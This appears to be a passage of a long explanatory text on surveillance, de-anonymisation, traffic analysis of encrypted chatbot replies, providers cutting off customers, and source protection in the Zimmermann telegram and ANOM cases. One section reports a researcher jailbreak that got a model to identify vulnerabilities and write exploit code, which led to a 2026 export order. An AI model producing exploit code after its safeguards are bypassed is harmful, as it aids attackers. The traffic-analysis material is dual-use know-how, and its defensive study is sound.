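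Making data less precise protects people only from a searcher who knows very little about them. When de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues reduced each purchase to a 15-day window, a group of 350 shops and a rough price range, knowing four purchases was enough to single out fewer than 15 percent of people, but knowing ten was enough for more than 80 percent.

Critics raised two objections to these results. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization"* (2015) argues that the card study merely renamed uniqueness. This objection has some merit, because a unique record identifies someone only to a searcher with accurate outside information about them. The second objection was that people would be much harder to single out in larger datasets. Khaled El Emam, a privacy researcher, estimated that four points would single out only about 1 percent of people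 in a dataset of some 20 million.

*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested El Emam's method on phone records. Using data on 200,000 people, the method predicted that two points would single out 30 percent of a million people, but the true figure was about 70 percent. The paper's own model estimates that four points would single out 93 percent of 60 million people. The paper also derives a lower bound, which is only 22 percent for four points but 87 percent for five. The simple formula also suggests that a larger population offers little protection, since one extra point would more than offset a 60-fold increase in population if each point excludes 999 people in a thousand.

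The figure varies by place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75 percent of people in Shenzhen, China, and that adding more points raised this only to about 80 percent.

Outside information is often easy to find. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) describes how three tweets by a state politician named Carbines were enough to identify his card in released Australian transport-card data. No other card had been used at the same three stations at the times he mentioned.

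An operator whose records include names can also use those records to identify people in someone else's data. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) concludes that a bank or card company could probably find a customer's file in supposedly anonymous Australian medical records if the customer had paid for even a few doctor's visits or prescriptions by card.

### Inferring what people say to chatbots

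*Traffic analysis* means inferring the content of encrypted packets from their size, timing and direction. It works because common encryption methods add only a fixed amount to a message's length. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) describes such leaks as a by-product of efficient design, not a defect in the encryption. A service could largely prevent them by making every packet the same size and sending packets at a constant rate, but this would waste bandwidth and slow its replies.

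Chatbots are particularly exposed because many send their answers one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. If a service adds 100 bytes to each token, then "That", " is" and " illegal", which have 4, 3 and 8 characters counting spaces, travel as packets of 104, 103 and 108 bytes. Many phrases share this pattern of lengths, but a long answer narrows the possibilities greatly. Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess the text from these lengths. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27 percent of responses and inferred the topic of 53 percent.

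In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect a single topic in encrypted conversations with 28 models from major providers. They used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version to every model 100 times. For comparison, they asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on packet sizes and timings, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

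They scored each classifier on how well it combined *precision* (the share of flagged conversations that were about the topic) with *recall* (the share of conversations about the topic that it flagged). A perfect classifier would score 100 percent, and guessing would score about 50. The best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models. Google's Gemini models were harder to monitor, at 82 to 84 percent, and two Amazon models were harder still.

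### When the topic is rare

Nearly half of the conversations in this experiment were about money laundering. A real eavesdropper would be looking for something much rarer and face the same problem of false alarms as a bank that screens its customers. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a case with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. The table shows results for five of the models.

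| Model | Laboratory score | Precision when catching 5% of target conversations | Precision at 20% | Precision at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, hosted by Microsoft | 93.4% | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

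An eavesdropper willing to miss most target conversations can apparently avoid false alarms with many of the models. Trying to catch half of those conversations produces mostly false alarms for DeepSeek V3, despite its laboratory score of 98.3 percent.

Even the figures of 100 percent are less certain than they look. They seem to reflect a test in which the classifier raised no false alarms on about 2,300 unrelated questions. (A single false alarm in that test would give a precision of 10.5 percent when catching half the targets, and four of the models have exactly that figure.) At 95 percent confidence, a result of no false alarms is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.13 percent. At that rate, there would be 13 false alarms in 10,000 conversations, and if an eavesdropper caught a fifth of the targets, only 1.5 percent of the flagged conversations would be real targets.

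An eavesdropper would probably do better than this worst case, since 17 models gave clean results, though all the tests drew on the same pool of questions. Those questions were also mostly unlike the target, and a question about tax havens might be much harder to tell apart from one about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative interpretation, but they also point out that a real eavesdropper could collect more training data and observe several conversations by the same person.

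Researchers who try to recognise visits to particular websites have the same difficulty. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) therefore reports precision for a given ratio of non-target visits to target visits.

### The providers' fixes and later attacks

McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some others declined, and several never replied.

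OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of an answer, as Cloudflare did after earlier work by Weiss and colleagues. In a test on GPT-4o mini hosted by Microsoft, this padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. The drop matters because, as the table shows, precision can fall sharply at scores around 93 percent when the topic is rare. McDonald and Bar Or judge that the padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques.

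Providers can also send several tokens at a time. Sending five at a time lowered the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini by only 3.5 points, although grouping worked much better for most other models tested. Sending fake packets lowered the same score by 4.8 points but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the defences of services including OpenAI and DeepSeek, found that significant information still leaked, and built a system to recover both sides of a conversation. Their findings are hard to reconcile with McDonald and Bar Or's judgement, and only a test on ordinary traffic, where the targets are rare, could show which is closer to the truth.

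Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collected 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. They identified the model from the traffic alone with 97.7 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 10 percent. They identified which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as writing code or summarising a text, with 76.7 percent accuracy. They also identified which of ten kinds of task a group of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) was working on, with up to 90.7 percent accuracy. They could still recognise tasks from the traffic of a single agent.

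These are laboratory figures. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, and every exchange they gave the classifier belonged to a category it had been trained on, with the start and end already marked. An eavesdropper on a real network would have to find the relevant exchanges among all the other traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* adds that such an observer must train a classifier for each agent and provider, and even then can't tell which user or program produced the traffic.

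The company that runs a chatbot normally needs none of these methods, since its servers receive the conversation in readable form.

### Encrypted server names

One web server can host thousands of sites, so a browser has to send the requested site's name before the encrypted connection is ready. Traditionally the name is sent unencrypted, and the carrier can read it. With a newer method, Encrypted Client Hello, the website's operator publishes a key in the domain-name system (the internet's address book). The browser uses the key to encrypt the name, and the carrier sees only a general name that many sites share.

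Chrome and Firefox have supported the method since 2023. Websites have been slower to adopt it, and much of the support comes from Cloudflare, which can turn it on for its customers' sites.

The method helps only if the browser also encrypts its request to the domain-name system, because an unencrypted request reveals the site's name. The carrier still sees the site's numerical address, so the method does almost nothing for a site that has an address to itself. Sites that share Cloudflare's addresses are better protected from carriers, but Cloudflare still knows which site each visitor wants. The method therefore reduces what many smaller operators can see without reducing what a large hub operator can see.

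A carrier can also block connections when it cannot identify the site being visited. In late 2024, Russia began blocking connections that used Cloudflare's version of Encrypted Client Hello, which hides the site's name. People had to reveal the name again or lose access to the site.

### Confidential computing

*Confidential computing* protects data while a cloud machine is working on it. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the provider's software can read only scrambled data. To show the customer that the machine is protected and running the right program, the processor computes a digital fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer's system checks the signature and fingerprint before sending the keys that decrypt the data.

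Intel and AMD sell processors with this feature, and Nvidia offers a version for the chips that run AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent out machines that use it. WhatsApp relies on it for some optional AI features, such as message summaries, so that its owner, Meta, should not be able to read the messages. For most cloud work, however, it remains an option that the customer has to choose, and there seems to be no reliable public figure for how much work runs this way. (Homomorphic encryption, which allows a machine to calculate with data it never decrypts, would make special hardware unnecessary, but it is still far too slow for most purposes.)

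The provider of a shielded machine still knows who rents it, how long it runs and how much data it exchanges, and can turn it off at any time. If the program inside sends a chatbot's answers token by token, the packet sizes are as visible as they would be from any other machine. A flaw in the program can also expose data that the hardware protects.

The customer also has to trust the chipmaker and, to some extent, the provider's staff, who have physical access to the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems using equipment costing less than $1,000, inserted between the processor and its memory. An attacker with such keys could make an unprotected machine pass the customer's checks. Intel and AMD do not claim that their products withstand physical attacks of this kind.

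## Cloud and platform providers that cut off customers

A cloud provider can switch off a customer's machine even when it can't read what the machine is running. It can also end access to email accounts and AI models by changing a setting, because they run on its computers. Providers have cut customers off to enforce their own rules, to obey a government, or because they feared that continuing might be illegal. The reason determines whom the customer can appeal to and what would restore the service.

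### Amazon and Parler

Parler was a lightly moderated social network, popular with supporters of Donald Trump, that rented its servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 9 January 2021, three days after a mob attacked the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend the company's account just before midnight the next day. AWS said it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence in recent weeks and that Parler could not moderate its site well enough to meet AWS's terms. No government had ordered the suspension. Google and Apple removed Parler's app from their stores the same weekend.

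Parler's whole site went offline. The company sued, arguing that its contract entitled it to thirty days' notice, but on 21 January a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. The contract let AWS suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules, and Parler had not denied breaking them.

A provider's market share understates its power when its competitors have the same reason to turn the customer away. AWS had only about a third of the cloud market, but Parler told the court that at least six large hosting companies had refused it. Parler reopened on 15 February, five weeks after the cut-off, on servers run by SkySilk, a small company in Los Angeles, but users' old posts were missing. Its app returned to the iPhone in May 2021 and to Google's store in September 2022.

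### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the US Treasury put Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), on its sanctions list because of the court's investigations of Israel and the United States. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Neither the date of the cut-off nor the notice he received is public.

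Microsoft says it was in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and that it never suspended its services to the court. Khan could be disconnected without the court losing service, because the court was the customer and Khan was one of its users. Microsoft's wording doesn't make clear whether its own staff or the court's administrators disabled the account, or what would have happened to the court's contract if the court had objected.

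American sanctions forbid US companies to provide services to a listed person, so Microsoft had a legal reason to worry. But the underlying statute exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value, and it isn't clear whether that covers a work email account. Microsoft's later conduct suggests that the law left it some discretion. When the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges under the same executive order in June 2025, Microsoft told The New York Times that it had not suspended their accounts and that it had changed its policy since Khan's case.

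### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy owns a refinery with about 8 percent of India's refining capacity, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 percent of Nayara. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara employees' access to Outlook email and the messaging service Teams. Nayara said it received no notice and lost access to its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full.

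Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and petitioned the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, after an outage of about eight days, and said it was talking with the EU about continued service.

Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. EU sanctions bar Microsoft's European subsidiaries from supplying "economic resources" to a company on the sanctions list, but it is debatable whether an email subscription counts as one. Microsoft cut off the service first and settled the legal question afterwards, as a bank might with a doubtful customer.

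### What Microsoft could learn about Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. They said about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were stored in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland.

Microsoft's terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but the company had promised not to look at its customers' content. So it had outside lawyers review its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that these records supported parts of the reporting. The records showed how much storage the Israeli defence ministry used in the Netherlands and that the ministry used Microsoft's AI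 services. Microsoft then disabled a set of storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry but continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

Such records show much less on their own. The Guardian equated 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours of audio, which implies roughly music-quality sound. The same space could hold ten times as many hours of compressed phone calls, or far fewer hours of drone video. In May 2025, a Microsoft review found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken the company's terms. The later review succeeded largely because journalists with sources inside the unit had told Microsoft what to look for. Smith acknowledged that these sources had information Microsoft could not access.

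Microsoft gave the unit a few days' formal notice, but newspaper reports had given it seven weeks' warning. According to The Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to put them on AWS. An Israeli official said the cut-off had done no operational damage. By enforcing its policy, Microsoft lost even the billing records that might have shown what the unit did next.

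### The letter to Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models that share the same underlying system, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an *"is informed" letter* from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. This one required Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report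 carried by News Times. The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models kept working. Like Starlink before Ukraine's whitelist, Anthropic could easily block access but couldn't tell which users it was supposed to block.

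**The disputed reason**

The letter gave no specific security concern. Anthropic later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes both sides of the dispute in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

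That is a strong point if the tests were fair, but Anthropic ran them itself and had a commercial interest in the result. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's tests.

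On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The list covered around 100 organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds had to wait longer.

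Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to some future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Even after the formal controls ended, it was still consulting the government about which other partners could have Mythos 5.

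Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. No statute specifically required such approval. The order targeted foreign users, but the American provider changed its behaviour to get access restored.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export-control law covers giving technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States. A Fable 5 user sends questions and receives answers but never obtains the *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this exchange as a release of the technology. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also doesn't count giving a compiled program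 to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person could reconstruct the source code from it.

The government's best counterargument rests on *distillation*, in which a competitor asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Rozenshtein raises another possibility, that some individual answers are controlled technology, such as those that help someone develop cyberattack tools. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weaker basis for banning all foreign use.

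The regulation cited in the letter also fits the order poorly, because it concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, while the order applied to every foreigner. Rozenshtein still finds the legal framework plausible on its face, though he points out that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Anthropic complied and the government withdrew the order a week later.

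### The cases side by side

| Case | Who decided, and why | Notice | What stopped | Time until service returned | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, 2021 | AWS, under its own rules on violent content | About 30 hours | The whole social network | Never at AWS; five weeks elsewhere | SkySilk |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Microsoft, in contact with the court, because of US sanctions | Not public | One official's email | No public report of a return | Proton Mail |
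| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft, because of EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | Email and Teams | About 8 days | Rediff |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft, under its own rules on mass surveillance | Days, after seven weeks of publicity | Some storage and AI services | No public report of a return | AWS, reportedly |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Anthropic, on the Commerce Department's order | About 90 minutes for Anthropic, none for customers | Both models, for everyone | 14 days for some users of Mythos 5; 18 to 19 for Fable 5 | Older Claude models and competitors' models |

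AWS enforced its own policy against Parler, as Microsoft did against Unit 8200. Public pressure contributed to both decisions, but no law required either company to act, and only the company itself could reverse its decision.

Obedience is harder to distinguish from excessive caution, because a cautious company also says that it is following the law. Restoring service before the law changes suggests that the law didn't require the cutoff. Nayara was still under EU sanctions when Microsoft restored its email, so the suspension was probably over-compliance, although Microsoft may have received private assurances from the EU in the meantime. In Khan's case, the judges' uninterrupted email also suggests over-compliance, but less clearly, because nobody outside Microsoft knows what legal advice it had.

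Anthropic restored access only after the government had lifted its controls, so it was obeying an order. It also cut off Americans, which the order's text did not require, but it had little choice with 90 minutes to comply and no means of checking nationality. A company that already verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Such checks would make a future order less disruptive at home but also easier for the government to issue.

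The length of an outage is a poor guide to the harm it causes. Fable 5 was only three days old when Anthropic withdrew it, so few businesses can have depended on it, and those that did could go back to the models they had used the week before. Users of Mythos 5 probably lost more. Anthropic says no other model is as good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so the security teams that relied on it had no equivalent.

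### Did the United States lack the institutions?

The June 2026 order is hard to reconcile with Farrell and Newman's 2019 judgement that Washington lacked the institutions to make internet companies exclude anyone, except in truly compelling cases such as child pornography. Their one example of open pressure for a political end dates from 2009, when an American official asked Twitter to postpone maintenance so that the service would stay up during protests in Iran.

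Only two of the five cases, Khan's and Anthropic's, bear directly on this judgement. AWS made its own decision about Parler, as Microsoft did about Unit 8200, and the sanctions on Nayara were European. Khan's case is ambiguous because Microsoft may have done more than the law required. The letter to Anthropic is a clear counterexample, because the US government ordered an American technology company to deny a service to almost everyone outside the country, and the company complied within hours.

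The judgement was probably too strong even in 2019. In May of that year, the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist, and Google stopped supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. That October, Adobe said it would close every account in Venezuela to comply with an American sanctions order, then kept them open after the American government granted it a licence. The exceptions in the Iran sanctions are further evidence, since a government that has to write exceptions to keep companies operating already has considerable power to stop them.

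Farrell and Newman's other explanation, that Washington preferred an open internet, has held up better. The export-control bureau and its "is informed" letters existed well before 2026, and the bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The main change was the government's willingness to use them against an AI service. The institutions also changed somewhat, since Congress had passed the current export-control statute only in 2018, and the letter cited one of its provisions on emerging technologies.

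The government has still not shown that it could win in court if a company refused. Congress has not clearly authorised controls on remote access, and a company willing to risk penalties might have persuaded a court to suspend the order. But the government may not need to win often. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the president's voluntary process for sharing models before release. He also said that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications get. The commerce secretary can therefore act faster, and with fewer checks, than the EU could when it needed unanimity to disconnect a bank from SWIFT.

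### How customers and governments responded

In April 2025, before Khan's lost email became public, Microsoft tried to reassure its European customers by promising to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise doesn't guarantee that service will continue during the case. It would have been little help against an order like the one Anthropic received, which took effect the same evening.

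Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the ICC would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. In January 2026, France announced that its civil servants would stop using Teams and Zoom by 2027 and switch to a French government service called Visio. Several Indian ministries adopted software from the Indian company Zoho after the Nayara case. Some of these plans were older than the cut-offs, so the cut-offs probably did more to speed them up than to cause them.

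Moving an office's email is much easier than replacing a large cloud provider. Synergy Research, a market analysis firm, estimated in 2025 that European companies held about 15 percent of Europe's cloud market, while three American companies held about 70 percent. Switching to another American provider, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do, protects a customer against one company's policies but not against an order from the US government.

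Customers of AI models have even fewer alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning or any contractual remedy. They consider it unrealistic for most countries to train their own leading models, because the cost multiplies by two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic hardware, and keeping *open-weight* models in reserve. Anyone can download such a model's weights and run it independently, so the developer can't switch it off.

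Customers who use an open-weight model to guard against a cut-off get a weaker model. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the leading American models on a simulated attack against a corporate network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from them. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that open-weight models are more politically exposed than people tend to assume, so relying on one replaces the risk of a sudden cut-off with other risks.

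There seems to be no public count of customers who left Anthropic because of the suspension. Customers had little reason to leave immediately, because the outage was short and Anthropic's older models were available, but a company choosing a supplier for a hospital or a power grid might well give the episode more weight.

Members of Congress from both parties objected to how the department had acted. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that it was making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to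 block unsafe models, but called for a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts.

Anthropic has also begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is for others to find. Anthropic says the jailbreak that led to the June order would score very low on the first measure. But a voluntary scale doesn't bind the Commerce Department, which could issue another letter based on its own unpublished assessment.

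## When using a secret source exposes it: the Zimmermann telegram and the ANOM phones

Secret information is of little use until someone acts on it, but acting on it can reveal the source. If police arrest a smuggler at a meeting he arranged by text message, he has reason to suspect that his phone is being monitored. A hidden observer therefore has to decide which opportunities are worth the risk of exposure. British codebreakers faced this choice in 1917, as did police who ran a phone service for criminals from 2018 to 2021.

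### How cutting Germany's cables made its messages readable

Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August 1914. Early the next morning, the cable ship *Alert* left Dover, and within hours its crew had cut the undersea cables that carried almost all of Germany's communications with the outside world, according to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*. (Some older histories name the ship as the *Telconia*, but the Offensive Cyber Working Group's *CS Alert* (2021) also identifies it as the *Alert*.)

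The main purpose was to deny Germany the use of its cables. But German telegrams to the Americas now had to travel through neutral countries or over cables that crossed enemy territory. Britain had posted censors at its cable stations from Malta to Hong Kong as the war began. In Britain, 180 censors handled 50,000 messages a day, and another 400 censors worked overseas. Together they handled 80 million messages over the whole war.

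Cutting off a target helps a watcher only if the watcher can also read the messages the target sends by its next route. A bank cut off from SWIFT usually becomes harder to watch, but when Britain cut Germany's telegraph cables, Germany's messages moved to routes that Britain controlled.

By 1917, Germany was sending some coded messages to Washington over the American government's diplomatic cables, which passed through London. The British navy's codebreaking office, known as Room 40, was reading this traffic. On 16 January, the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used this route to send his ambassador in Washington a message to forward to Mexico. Zimmermann wrote that Germany would begin unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February and that, if the United States then entered the war, Germany would offer Mexico an alliance, money and the recovery of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The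 Germans told the American ambassador in Berlin that the coded text concerned the Allies' reply to President Wilson, so American diplomats transmitted it without knowing that it proposed an alliance against their own country.

### A cover story for the telegram

Britain badly wanted the United States in the war, but *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in the NSA's journal Cryptologic Quarterly, describes three problems with handing over the text. Germany might realise that Britain had broken its codes. The Americans might realise that Britain was reading their diplomatic traffic. Room 40's version also still had gaps, which might make the Americans doubt that it was genuine.

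Captain William Hall, who ran Room 40, solved all three problems. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the telegram to Mexico over a commercial line, with a new date and heading, and in an older code that Britain could read almost completely. Hall's agents bribed an employee of the Mexico City telegraph office for this copy, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*. If the published text matched the Mexican copy, Germany would look for a leak in the Americas. The British were prepared to lose the older code, a less valuable source, to protect a better one.

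The British also held the telegram for more than two weeks after the United States broke off relations with Germany on 3 February over the submarine campaign, hoping that America would enter the war without it. They gave it to the American ambassador in London on 22 February, and newspapers published it on 1 March. American officials had retrieved the coded original from Western Union's Washington office, and an embassy official in London deciphered it with a key from Room 40. Wilson could then truthfully say that he had the message from his own people. Zimmermann settled any remaining doubt by admitting that he had written it.

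A German investigation reported on 4 April and reached the conclusions Hall wanted. The investigators thought it more likely that someone had leaked the text than that the Americans had broken the codes. The published version carried the date on which the embassy in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico. It also had no gaps, even in "Arizona", which took four code groups to spell, and the investigators doubted that codebreakers could have recovered it so completely. They suspected the Washington embassy, where twelve mid-level officials had access to the file.

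The Germans also reasoned that if the Americans could read the older code, they would have published other messages sent in it. In effect, the Germans estimated what their enemies knew from what they had used, so every message that Britain read but did not use made the cover story more believable.

The secret outlasted the war. Room 40's former head gave the first detailed public account of its work in a lecture in December 1927, according to a later lecture published by the NSA. Hints had appeared earlier, notably in Winston Churchill's 1923 history of the war, and historians often count them among the reasons the German navy adopted the Enigma cipher machine. The United States did not learn until the 1930s that Britain had been reading its messages, as Ehrman (2013) notes in a review of Thomas Boghardt's book *The Zimmermann Telegram*.

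It is less clear how much Britain gained. The historian of codebreaking David Kahn, quoted in the Foreign Office Historians' *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), thought no other single feat of codebreaking had such enormous consequences. But Boghardt argues that the uproar was short and changed few minds, and that Wilson asked for war because of the submarine attacks. The timing fits either view, since the declaration of war on 6 April followed both the uproar and the attacks. If Boghardt is right, Britain risked an excellent source for a modest gain, although Hall could hardly have known that in February.

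### ANOM: a phone service run by the police

In 2018 the FBI shut down Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. Lucas (2021) reported for NPR that the FBI then began working with a confidential source who was developing a similar product. The result was ANOM, a phone that could exchange encrypted messages but not make calls or browse the web. Buyers had to know someone who sold the phones. In the United States a six-month subscription cost about $1,700, according to Courthouse News.

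Each ANOM phone secretly sent a second copy of every message to a server in another country, which regularly passed the data to the FBI. *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, 2021) compares this to a blind copy of an email. The encryption kept out other eavesdroppers, but not the people who controlled the app.

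Distributors sold more than 12,000 phones to over 300 criminal groups in more than 100 countries. The FBI catalogued over 27 million messages, an average of about 2,250 per phone. Users discussed drug shipments openly and sent photographs of them, including one of cocaine hidden among pineapples and bananas.

Police also gained users for ANOM by shutting down its competitors. Demand rose after European investigators announced in July 2020 that they had dismantled EncroChat, and it rose much more after American authorities closed Sky Global in March 2021. Security Magazine reports that the operation deliberately drove Sky's customers towards ANOM. Police had used the same method in 2017. They closed AlphaBay, then the most popular English-language market on the dark web, and many of its users moved to Hansa, a market that Dutch police had secretly taken over. As in 1914, cutting off one channel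 pushed its users onto another that the watcher could read.

**Acting without being noticed.** The police couldn't wait until the operation ended to use everything they learned, because some messages discussed killing people. They acted on more than 150 threats to life while the service was running. Australian police disrupted 20 threats to kill, according to KCBX. Of the 800 arrests the authorities had counted by 8 June 2021, a little over 500 took place in the final two days, so nearly 300 must have come earlier.

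ANOM stayed secret through all 150 interventions. If each had carried an independent 2 percent risk of exposing it, the chance of it staying secret would have been only about 5 percent, so the real risk was probably lower. There was only about one intervention for every two criminal groups, so few users would have seen a pattern, and those whose plans failed could blame an informant or a rival.

On 7 June 2021, over 9,000 police officers began searching more than 700 locations, and the next day prosecutors announced that the FBI had been running ANOM. Prosecutors would have struggled to keep the secret much longer after so many arrests, because they needed the messages as evidence in court. An intelligence agency that never has to prove a case can hide its source more easily.

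The announcement did not explain the choice of date, but the source was becoming less secure. An FBI affidavit indicated that the foreign court order that allowed the copying would expire on 7 June. In March, an anonymous blogger who had examined one of the phones called ANOM a scam, although the post later disappeared. ANOM's fast growth gave the police more to read, but it also meant more customers who might look closely at their phones.

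Officials also wanted the exposure. Randy Grossman, the acting US attorney, said they aimed to "shatter any confidence" in the industry that sells such phones. An FBI official said he hoped criminals would fear that the police were running whichever platform they used. This attempt to create a chilling effect among criminals had limited success. In late 2024, European and Australian police announced that they had broken into Ghost and Matrix, two more encrypted services popular with criminals, so thousands of people had evidently kept buying or using such services.

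By February 2025, the investigation had led to about 1,200 arrests and the seizure of more than 12 tons of cocaine, 300 firearms and $58 million in various currencies, according to *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*, from the same US attorney's office. That is about one arrest for every ten phones. Eight of the 17 distributors charged in San Diego had been extradited, and all eight had pleaded guilty after a federal court refused to exclude the messages from evidence.

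### A model of when to use a source

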